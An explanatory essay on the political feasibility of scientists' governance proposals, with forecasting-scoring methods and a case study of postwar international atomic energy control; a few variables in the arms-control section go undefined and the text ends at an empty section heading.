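# How well scientists judge the political feasibility of their own governance proposals

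## What political feasibility means and how a judgement of it can be checked

A proposal is politically feasible if identifiable people or institutions could bring it about, given realistic assumptions about their interests and powers. Feasibility matters to anyone who drafts a law or treaty, and especially to scientists, because those who first understand a new danger are often the first to propose rules for containing it. Physicists did so for atomic weapons in the 1940s, molecular biologists for recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) in the 1970s, and artificial intelligence researchers in the 2020s. Such rules work only if governments, companies and rival states accept them, and scientists can understand a danger well without knowing what those actors will accept.

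A scientist who overestimates a proposal's chance of adoption makes an over-optimistic error, and one who underestimates it makes an over-pessimistic error. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Southwood argues that both can do harm. The survey cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as an example of what can happen when political thinking takes too little account of institutions and human motives. It also says that misguided ideas about feasibility lead people to settle for too little and to excuse politicians too easily.

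### Desirable, workable, feasible, likely

People often confuse four properties of a proposal. A proposal is desirable if the world would be better with it. It is technically workable if it would achieve its purpose once in force, using the instruments and knowledge available. It is politically feasible if someone could put it into force. Its probability of adoption is how likely someone is to do so by a stated date, given what the actors involved will probably choose.

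Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that analysts used the term much less precisely than "economic" or "technical" feasibility, and often confused it with political cost or political opportunity. Majone instead defined it through constraints. *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy* (Skodvin, 2007) quotes the definition of a constraint as a feature of the environment that can affect a policy's results and "is not under the control of the policy maker". A proposal is feasible if it satisfies every relevant constraint. The political constraints are limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and the rules of the institutions involved.

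On this definition, anyone who calls a proposal infeasible must identify the particular constraint that blocks it. Strong opposition is not enough, but opponents become a constraint when the politicians who represent them can change the result of a vote. Skodvin cites the Norwegian carbon dioxide tax, from which energy-intensive industries on the mainland won an exemption. The offshore petroleum sector had to accept a rising tax burden through the 1990s, although it carried much more weight in the economy.

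Under Majone's definition, something is either feasible or not. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) adds degrees. It treats feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and a context, and proposes two tests, which Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017) reproduces in full. Under the categorical test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if the action is compatible with every hard constraint, one that nobody can breach anywhere, such as a law of logic. Under the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if, given soft constraints (those that vary with circumstances), the agent is more likely to achieve it *if the agent tries*.

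That last condition separates feasibility from probability. Southwood's example is that Australia could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly will not. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of passing a certain law if it tries, and a 5% chance of trying. The law is highly feasible for that government, but its probability of adoption is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%.

One problem with the conditional definition is that an action can count as feasible even when the actor is too afraid to try it. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and cannot bring himself to enter the water to save someone drowning. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the definition, which many people find wrong. Similarly, a government can have full legal power to give up a weapon but fear a rival too much to attempt it. This is a reason to require realistic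 assumptions about actors' interests as well as their powers.

Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". They illustrate this with a woman called Anna who might cross a lake. Her crossing is *plausible* if we suppose that she gets a boat and takes up sailing, which is a consistent story, although nothing shows that she will do either. It is *feasible* if she has a boat and is learning to sail, since there is now evidence for the assumptions. She will *probably* cross soon if she has a boat, can sail it and needs something on the other shore. Only the estimate of probability depends on what Anna is likely to choose. Whether the crossing would do her any good is a separate question.

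Writers define political feasibility differently. Webber, whom Skodvin quotes, defined it as a "relative likelihood" that a proposal could pass and work, which makes it almost the same as probability. A more common mistake is to confuse feasibility with desirability. Jewell and Cherp argued in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2019) that much writing on climate policy does this by dwelling on the benefits of action and the motives for it. In their view, feasibility depends on the cost to each actor and that actor's capacity to bear it. A person who has just discovered a danger can easily make this mistake, because they see the benefits of acting on it vividly and will bear few of the costs.

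### Feasible for whom?

Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* describes a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. One person cannot pick them all in time, but a fruit-pickers' union can. A crowd of individuals with no way of deciding together may not be able to, however large it is. We can therefore judge whether picking the grapes is feasible only after specifying which agent would pick them.

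The same holds for rules about dangerous technology. A chemist who proposes banning a chemical can publish, testify and talk to legislators, but only the legislature can vote for the ban. A scientist may therefore be right that the legislature could act but badly wrong about the chance of persuading it to. Treaties are harder still, because no single agent can adopt one. As Southwood points out, every member of a group may be able to do its own part even though the group cannot work together.

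Analysts also differ over whose choices they treat as fixed. Jewell and Cherp discuss a study in which Jenkins estimated that the highest tolerable carbon price in the United States was about a hundredth of the damage the emissions cause. Jenkins took the resistance of businesses and consumers as given but left American policy makers free to choose, because the advice was meant for them. This is sensible for an adviser, but a forecaster has to predict everyone's choices, including those of the policy makers.

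Feasibility also depends on the date. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese now, but can learn by enrolling in a class. Similarly, a proposal that nobody could adopt this year may be feasible in ten years, partly because of what its supporters do in the meantime.

### The inside view and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of making an estimate in 1993, and Jewell and Cherp apply the distinction to climate policy. Someone who takes the inside view considers the plan, the obstacles and a story of how skill and commitment will overcome them. Someone who takes the outside view "ignores the details of the case at hand" and consults the statistics of similar cases. Those cases form a reference class, and the share of them that succeeded is the base rate. For example, a physicist with a draft treaty who took the inside view would consider how to win over each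 government that objects. To take the outside view, the physicist would count how many comparable drafts governments had accepted. If they had accepted two out of twenty, the physicist would start with an estimate of 10% and would need a specific reason to move far from it.

Both views have known faults. Adding detail to an inside view can make people more confident in a story without making the story more likely, and Jewell and Cherp warn that this happens even when the details are barriers. The outside view depends on the choice of reference class, and they know of no fail-safe way to choose one. Critics also object that the future will differ from the past. Jewell and Cherp reply that the forces expected to make it different, such as strong policy and falling costs, were already present in past cases, as was the resistance that held them back. Their own method plots a proposal among past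 cases in a "feasibility space" to use both views.

### Scoring a stated probability

Others can check an estimate only if it is definite enough. "Likely" is too vague, but a numerical probability can be checked, at least over many cases. The first thing to check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives an example with 64 forecasts. Twelve events had a forecast of 75%, and nine of them happened, which is perfect calibration. Eight had a forecast of 0%, but two of them happened.

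The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, introduced for weather forecasts. For each event, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* events:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the errors for the event and for its absence, and so ran from 0 to 2.)

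Suppose five scientists each propose a rule, and governments adopt one of the five. Beforehand, one observer gave each proposal a 70% chance of adoption, and another gave each 10%.

| | Observer who said 70% | Observer who said 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The adopted proposal | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Each of the four others | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Total | 0.09 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.05 | 0.81 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.85 |
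| Brier score | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The pessimist scores much better, despite a large penalty on the one success. The optimist scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, which always gives a score of 0.25.

Kolassa shows how to split the score into three parts, called uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both observers. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, which is (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25 for the optimist and (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 for the pessimist. Resolution is a credit for telling the events apart, and neither observer gets any because each gave all five proposals the same number. A third observer who gave 90% to the proposal that succeeded and 10% to each of the others would score 0.01. Someone who gave all five 20% would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.16, but their forecasts wouldn't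 help anyone decide which proposal to back.

This measure gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, as Brier intended. Someone who believes the chance is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and a worse one of 0.30 if they round down to zero.

But five cases are weak evidence of who forecasts better. Had governments adopted two of the proposals, the optimist and the pessimist would have tied at 0.33. With three adoptions, the optimist would have scored better, with 0.25 against the pessimist's 0.49. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a way to judge such gaps. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, chance alone produces a standard deviation of up to δ/√*N* in the difference between their average scores over *N* cases. In the example, that limit is 0.6/√5, or about 0.27, which is larger than the actual gap of 0.24. MacKay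 looks for a gap of about two standard deviations before concluding that one forecaster is really better.

Smaller differences in accuracy take far more data to detect. MacKay calculates that, for events with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who is ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. With five such events, a person who says 60% beats a person who correctly says 50% whenever three or more of them happen, which is half the time. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that even 100 independent questions were often too few to distinguish a perfect forecaster from a noticeably worse one. Related questions provide less information, so several arms-control proposals that all depended on relations between Washington and Moscow would amount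 to fewer independent cases than their number suggests.

### What the historical record leaves out

The small number of cases is a bigger problem because most lack a clear forecast. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasting exercises for a grant-making foundation and found few lessons, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, which makes their records impossible to interpret. Being right half the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90%. Scientists who proposed rules for their own fields rarely gave probabilities either, so later readers have to infer their expectations from letters, memoranda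 and what they did next. Psychologists' experiments on expert forecasters since the 1980s avoid this problem by asking for probabilities in advance.

Scientists may also propose measures that they don't expect to be adopted. A scientist who thinks a treaty has a one in twenty chance may still be right to press for it if the danger is great enough, and may ask for more than anyone expects to get, to leave room for bargaining. Rejection of that treaty would not be evidence of bad judgement. The scientist would have judged badly if they had believed the chance was much higher than it was. Public advocacy is weak evidence of what scientists privately believe, because advocates have every reason to sound hopeful.

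A judgement of feasibility can also affect the outcome. Jewell and Cherp caution that a feasibility assessment can rule out options too early. They also report the opposite complaint from critics of climate scenarios, who say that merely including a technology made it look feasible. Lawford-Smith quotes the philosopher Juha Räikkä on the tendency to reject new suggestions as "utopian". If enough influential people do that, nobody tries, and the proposal fails as they expected. Overly pessimistic errors are therefore harder to find than overly optimistic ones. A failed campaign leaves records, but an idea dropped at the first meeting may leave none, and people discover the mistake mainly when someone else persists and succeeds.

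Hindsight distorts the evidence that does survive. Lawford-Smith observes that we know the abolition of slavery was feasible because it happened, but people who asked the question a few centuries ago didn't have that evidence. Adoption proves that a proposal was feasible, but not that it was likely to be adopted. Nor does rejection prove that a proposal was infeasible, since the actors may simply have chosen not to adopt it.

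The best-known cases are also not a fair sample. Atomic energy, the nuclear test ban, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and climate change are famous because the stakes were high and the scientists prominent, so their success rate can't be used as a base rate for scientists' proposals in general. Muehlhauser notes that writers on long-range forecasting tend to pick either a few prescient or a few embarrassing examples, depending on which side they are arguing.

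These limits make it impossible to rank scientists by Brier score, but cases can still be compared by asking the same four questions about each. What did the scientists propose, in which version and to whom? What do documents written before the outcome show that they expected? What did governments or other bodies adopt, and when? What explains any gap between the expectation and the outcome? If the scientists overlooked a constraint they could have seen at the time, they misjudged feasibility. If the actors could have accepted the proposal but chose not to, the scientists at most misjudged its probability. If the gap resulted from an event nobody could have foreseen, they may not have made a mistake at all.

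## International control of atomic energy, 1944–1949

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs began proposing international control of them before anyone had tested one. Their plans required the United States to give up a weapon that no other country had, and the Soviet Union to let foreigners work on its territory. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the episode for lessons about AI, point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that nobody made comparable proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s. One of the plans nevertheless became official American policy in June 1946. It never became a treaty, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

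### Bohr and the Franck committee

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in 1943, wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project while the three countries were still allies, and to negotiate controls before the weapon existed. Borghi (2019), in *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity?*, traces part of Bohr's reasoning to letters from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza, who had invited him to the USSR. The letters convinced Bohr that the Soviets knew about the American project and had begun their own. If so, secrecy gained the Allies little and would lose them the Soviets' trust. Bohr's July 1944 memorandum for President Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it gave no details of how to verify an agreement, in what order to carry it out or what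 to do with existing weapons.

Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Roosevelt received him warmly in August, and Bohr left believing that the president agreed with him and would take the matter up with Churchill. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a note that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. The note also called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr had mistaken Roosevelt's friendliness for agreement and was clearly too optimistic about his proposal's chances.

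People with much more influence supported the idea itself. In the same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised the secretary of war to share basic scientific information with all countries and set up international inspections. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a report on how the bomb's first use would affect later agreements to control atomic weapons. They expected Soviet scientists to repeat the American work within a few years, and an arms race to begin as soon as the United States revealed the weapon. They recommended demonstrating it on an uninhabited site, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement needed. In their view mistrust was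 the main obstacle, since every government would want an agreement. This was an assumption about Stalin's aims, which they had no special knowledge of. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

Oppenheimer wanted Washington to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and a government committee accepted his advice. But at the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman only mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Borghi reports that Oppenheimer was outraged.

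### The Atomic Development Authority

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a plan to present to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the subject, which appointed five consultants in January 1946. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in under eight weeks, and it became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

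The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors produce from the rest. Producing nuclear power would require much the same mines, plants and reactors as making bombs. If nations owned these facilities and only promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose inside a legal plant. One plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would take a job policing other people's work. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

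Their solution was to take the dangerous activities away from nations altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would:

- survey the world for uranium and thorium, and own or lease every useful deposit;
- mine and refine the ore;
- build and run all plants that separated uranium-235 or made plutonium;
- have the only right to do research on atomic explosives;
- license nations to run safer reactors, and lease them the fuel.

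Ownership by the Authority would change what inspectors had to look for. Under the plan, a nation that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore, so the mine itself would be a "red light". The Authority's engineers would do much of the inspecting in the course of their ordinary work, and they would recognise new methods of evasion because they would also do the most advanced research. If they suspected a secret plant somewhere they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to an international court and ask for access.

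The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries where they stood, so Barnard and colleagues proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil, the others could take over those on theirs. They would have time to react, because the first country would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect a war.

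The Acheson–Lilienthal Report was strong as institutional design. Nobody has shown that inspectors could have policed competing national programmes with the instruments of 1946, and the consultants explained in detail why they thought it impossible. They gave much less attention to whether governments would agree, and wrote that they had not tried to discuss, "much less to try to settle", the problems of securing the agreement of other nations.

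### The weakness of denaturing

The report's technical claim about "denaturing" drew criticism almost at once. The consultants wanted to leave as much of the atomic industry as possible in national hands, and they relied on denaturing to make this safe. The Authority would mix into the fuel another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight) that made it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in a reactor. Chemical methods cannot separate two isotopes of one element, so a country that wanted to undo the mixing would need a large plant. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted a power reactor's fuel might take two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

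Newspaper readers took this to mean that denatured fuel was harmless. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, assembled a group of its scientists to correct the impression. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement that appeared in the State Department's press release of 9 April 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs. But they warned that a country might already have a secret plant, and that others would be unwise to count on even one year unless they could be reasonably sure it did not. They added that for some materials, denaturing would only make the weapons less powerful.

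Zaidi and Dafoe say flatly that denaturing was not technically possible. The claim is right for plutonium, since nearly any mixture of its isotopes can explode, but less fair for uranium. Most power reactors today run on uranium diluted well below the level a bomb requires, although a country with a separation plant can reverse the dilution.

This technical weakness also had political consequences. The consultants expected licensed reactors running on denatured fuel to supply about half of all atomic power. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to own nearly all of it. The consultants themselves had warned that a complete international monopoly might have disadvantages so great that nobody could put it into effect.

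### Baruch's changes

Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Oppenheimer, Acheson and Lilienthal saw the appointment as a severe setback. Baruch kept the Authority but changed several other parts of the plan.

The most prominent change was that Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The consultants had relied mainly on early warning, which would give other countries time to respond to a violation as they saw fit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch's automatic penalties went much further than the original report. They also conflicted with the United Nations Charter, which let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto action against an offender. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic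 Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch argued that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, and Baruch thought this left too little time for debate.

The veto had been one of Moscow's main conditions for joining the United Nations, and only Poland reliably voted with the Soviet Union on the twelve-member commission. Yet Baruch stood to gain little by removing the veto. As Zaidi and Dafoe observe, if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat without a vote.

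Baruch also gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining, and insisted on a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step. His motives are uncertain. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed, to keep the industry private, and to be seen as more than a messenger for other people's ideas. Borghi adds that Baruch and Byrnes both sat on the board of a mining corporation with large uranium interests.

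### Who would show their cards first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months of ratification. Each country would then have six months to pass laws against violations by its own citizens. The treaty did not provide for international inspection, so the Americans would have had to disarm and trust Stalin. Smith (1946) called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram from Moscow, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, and said that the basic issue was inspection. In July Gromyko answered such criticism at a private committee meeting, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Atomic Energy* (Papers Past). He said that the Security Council could impose sanctions under the Soviet plan, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated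 the importance of inspection.

The American plan had a corresponding fault, which predated Baruch. Barnard and colleagues had insisted that control of raw materials come first, because nothing else would work without it. Foreign geologists would have entered the Soviet Union at the start, while the United States would have handed over its theoretical knowledge, plants and bombs in later stages, on a timetable still to be negotiated. Acheson's committee assured readers that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

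In a letter to Truman in July 1946, Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its research had got, or how much uranium it had. He said the plan asked the Soviet Union to give up both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have abandoned the process after the early stages with little loss to itself. Wallace thought that Americans in the Soviet position would have made a counter-proposal for the record and put their real effort into building a bomb.

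Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the American and Soviet positions in the negotiations seemed irreconcilable from the start. The United States was reducing its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to hold back the Soviet army in Europe, so it wanted the Soviet Union to open up before the Americans disarmed. The Soviets relied on secrecy about the location of their factories and bases as a defence against atomic attack, and refused to open up until the Americans had disarmed.

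The Soviet Union shifted slightly on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a guide to papers from Stalin's files, reports that the Soviet scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn complained in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Baruch nonetheless forced a vote on 30 December, and ten members of the commission supported the American principles while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

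In June 1947 Gromyko presented a fuller scheme, in which an international commission would periodically inspect mines and plants and make special investigations when it suspected a violation. Nations would keep control of their facilities, and the ban on weapons would still have to take effect before inspections began. The Western majority rejected the scheme by nine votes to two in April 1948. On 17 May, after more than 200 meetings, the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

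### Transparency and security

Mistrust was only part of the reason for this deadlock. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) offer a general explanation for why rivals often build weapons when both would save money by agreeing not to. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure it is complying, but what a country reveals to prove its compliance can also help an enemy. The Belfer Center's seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, gives the example of monitoring that exposes targets or other military capabilities.

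The argument implies that an agreement is possible only if every country can, without endangering itself, allow enough transparency to convince its rival that it is complying. Otherwise, no level of inspection will work, even if both sides want to avoid an arms race.

For the Soviet Union in 1946, *c* was high because the country was vast and closed, and the Americans feared a project hidden inside it. *s* was very low because the country's main protection against American bombers was that their crews did not know where to go. The Authority's geologists would have needed access to much of the country and the right to return to any region as knowledge improved. Their work would have done much of the mapping an air force needed. On this view, Soviet leaders could have had sound military reasons to refuse, even if they had been willing to forgo the bomb.

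The consultants partly recognized this. They knew that access was "both a technical and a political problem", and they tried to lower *c* by having inspectors look for forbidden mines and plants, a simpler task than inspecting entire industries. They did not consider at length what else the survey would reveal. They also treated the timetable as a separate matter for governments to settle later, writing that it might decide whether the plan was acceptable but would not affect whether it worked. These two questions could not be separated for the survey, because it made the plan workable but was also the step Moscow had most reason to refuse.

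### A bad forecast or a long shot?

George Kennan, the American diplomat whose "Long Telegram" from Moscow in February 1946 had warned Washington about Soviet hostility, met atomic scientists on a lecture tour that summer and described them as political innocents. Bohr's judgment of Roosevelt supports that description, as does the Franck committee's belief that all governments would want an agreement.

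The evidence about Oppenheimer is more mixed. His *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) says the policy was based on a realistic view of the Soviet government. Most of those involved had thought that cooperation would mean "a reversal of past Soviet policy" and the repudiation of parts of Soviet political theory. They saw atomic energy as a chance to bring about this change because the field was new, international by tradition and free of established national controls. Oppenheimer also recalled two worries from the summer of 1945: that Soviet policy might already have hardened into almost total non-cooperation, and that the Western allies had damaged their own credibility by building the bomb in secret. If this account is accurate, those involved pursued the plan knowing it was unlikely to succeed.

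But Oppenheimer published the account in January 1948, when failure was obvious and he had reason to remember his doubts. Earlier documents give it only partial support. In a journal entry from the summer of 1946, which Borghi quotes at length, Lilienthal recorded that Oppenheimer expected Russia to use its veto and Americans to take this as proof of Russia's warlike intentions. The forecast was accurate, but Oppenheimer made it after Baruch's appointment, which he already considered a defeat. According to Goldschmidt, Oppenheimer was recommending by early 1947 that the United States break off the talks. Neither document shows what he expected while he was writing the report.

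The report itself is more hopeful. Barnard and colleagues wrote in March 1946 that they had finished their work "with a measure of confidence". They were confident that someone could devise a satisfactory plan, but they did not predict that governments would accept theirs. Yet they described how five men with very different backgrounds had started far apart and reached complete agreement after a month of studying the facts, and they believed that others could have a similar experience. Their agreement was poor evidence of how governments would behave, because all five were Americans, had no national interests to defend against one another and would lose nothing by agreeing. To readers who doubted that the plan was acceptable, they replied that they had looked for alternatives and found none tolerable.

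That reply gives a reason to try the plan, but not to expect it to succeed. Oppenheimer had accepted this by 1948, calling it "specious" to argue that some course must offer real security.

Together, the documents suggest that the authors knew their task was difficult but overestimated their chances. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise find every indication that the authors sincerely believed the plan could work. In the terms introduced earlier, they misjudged feasibility as well as probability, because Moscow's reliance on secrecy was a constraint they could have seen at the time. None of them gave numerical odds. The only ones on record here are Goldschmidt's, from a letter to colleagues in Paris the day after Gromyko presented the 1947 plan. He wrote that the chances of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He still thought the plan worth serious study because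 it might be a chance to avoid war.

### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Forecasters did give numbers for the related question of how long the American monopoly would last. The answer affected the bargaining, because officials who expected the monopoly to last 20 years had less reason to trade the bomb away than officials who expected it to last five. Groves, who gave the longest estimates, sat on Acheson's committee, which wrote that it seriously doubted whether any country other than Britain or Canada could build atomic weapons within five years.

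Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the main forecasts. Each error below is the time between the date a forecast implied and the first Soviet test, rounded to the nearest year. All the forecast dates were too late.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at normal peacetime effort | 3 to 6 |
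| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter" | 11 to 16 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 2 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 2 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years, and perhaps not before 1970 | 3 to 20 |
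| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | No date given; the test came 16 months later |
| CIA, earliest date | September 1948 | Mid-1950 | 1 |
| CIA, probable date | September 1948 | Mid-1953 | 4 |

A few people outside this list instead expected a rival bomb too soon. Bush and Conant's 1944 warning implied one by September 1948, about a year too early, and in December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought Russia might need only two years.

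Forecasts did not become more accurate over time. In October 1945 Szilard expected the Soviets to need six years to build a bomb, and they took just under four. In September 1948 the CIA thought they would probably need almost five more years, and they took 11 months. Gordin notes that "five years" had become a habitual answer. People who gave it in 1945 gave it again in 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept moving later. They also rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Everyone found the agreement on five years reassuring, but people had reached that number for different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

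Gordin rejects the conclusion that physicists understood the problem and General Groves did not. Physicists tended to regard the physics as the real secret of the bomb, although it was not especially difficult, and many of them knew from before the war how good their Soviet colleagues were. Groves thought, correctly, that the hard part was industrial. He also knew, as most forecasters did not, that he had secured 97% of the world's known uranium for the Western allies. Shortages of uranium and the poor state of Soviet heavy industry delayed the Soviet project more than anything else.

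Groves overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb because he assumed normal economic conditions. Stalin could divert resources from a destitute population without facing unrest, and he could seize factories from Central and Eastern Europe. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project also supplied details of the American design. Groves knew more about the spying than the other forecasters did, but he seems to have left it out of his estimates. He also probably gave industry too much weight, whereas Bethe and Seitz had also considered a country's technological ability and access to uranium. The physicists' shorter estimates came closer because Stalin removed much of the industrial delay Groves had expected. The physicists were partly right about Soviet science and partly lucky. Access to secret information did not help, since Compton and Oppenheimer knew more than most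 people and still expected a long wait.

### Could the talks have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. One way to test this is to imagine removing the causes one at a time.

Borghi blames the breakdown largely on the conditions Baruch added to the original report. If Baruch had presented the report unchanged, the talks would certainly have been less bitter. But the plan would still have begun with the raw materials survey and ended with the United States giving up its bombs, so the main Soviet objection would have remained.

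If Washington had offered to disarm early, Truman would have had to give up the weapon he was relying on to protect Europe in return for promises he could not check. Oppenheimer doubted that the United States was ready even for its own plan. He thought Americans longed for a world that would gladly leave the bomb in their sole possession, and that the only reason their serious objections had never surfaced was that the discussions were so unreal.

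The strongest argument that a chance was missed concerns 1945. Oppenheimer believed that the heads of government should have discussed the issue privately and early, before it went to a public forum where high policy was hard to settle. Washington had also weakened its case by asking for trust on atomic energy while denying that trust was possible in other disputes. Even so, Oppenheimer saw little in later events to suggest that faster or more generous action would have worked, and he thought that only a historian with access to Soviet decisions could say.

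Historians now have some access to Stalin's files, and what they have found favours the pessimists. The Wilson Center notes that Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's recollection is weak evidence because it came so late, and a government can build a weapon while bargaining over it, as the Americans were doing. Still, none of the documents from Stalin's files that the Wilson Center describes shows him willing to stop.

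A treaty to abolish atomic weapons was therefore very unlikely under any diplomacy the two governments might plausibly have tried. The prospects for a smaller agreement are harder to judge. Goldschmidt came to regret his part in what he called the "killing" of the 1947 Soviet plan. He did not think either power would have renounced the bomb, but the Soviets had said they would accept inspection of all their atomic facilities, including mines. More negotiation might have produced a treaty under which two countries kept small arsenals and the rest had none. In 1946 the United States had only about half a dozen bombs.

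He gave two reasons why the Western experts dismissed the offer. They were so convinced of the case for international ownership that they thought inspecting national plants was worthless, and they did not realise how close the Soviets were to a test. In April 1948 he helped to write the majority's statement, which called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. By 1986, 127 countries had renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which relies on the kind of periodic inspection that the majority had rejected. The comparison is imperfect, since the treaty let five countries keep their weapons. But the experts were too pessimistic on the narrower question of whether states would ever accept such terms.

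Goldschmidt also acknowledged that the Politburo may have made its offer only because it was sure of a refusal. The Soviet Union still demanded that the Americans disarm first, and the West never tested whether the Soviets would drop that condition.

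## Pugwash, the nuclear test ban and missile defence, 1955–1972

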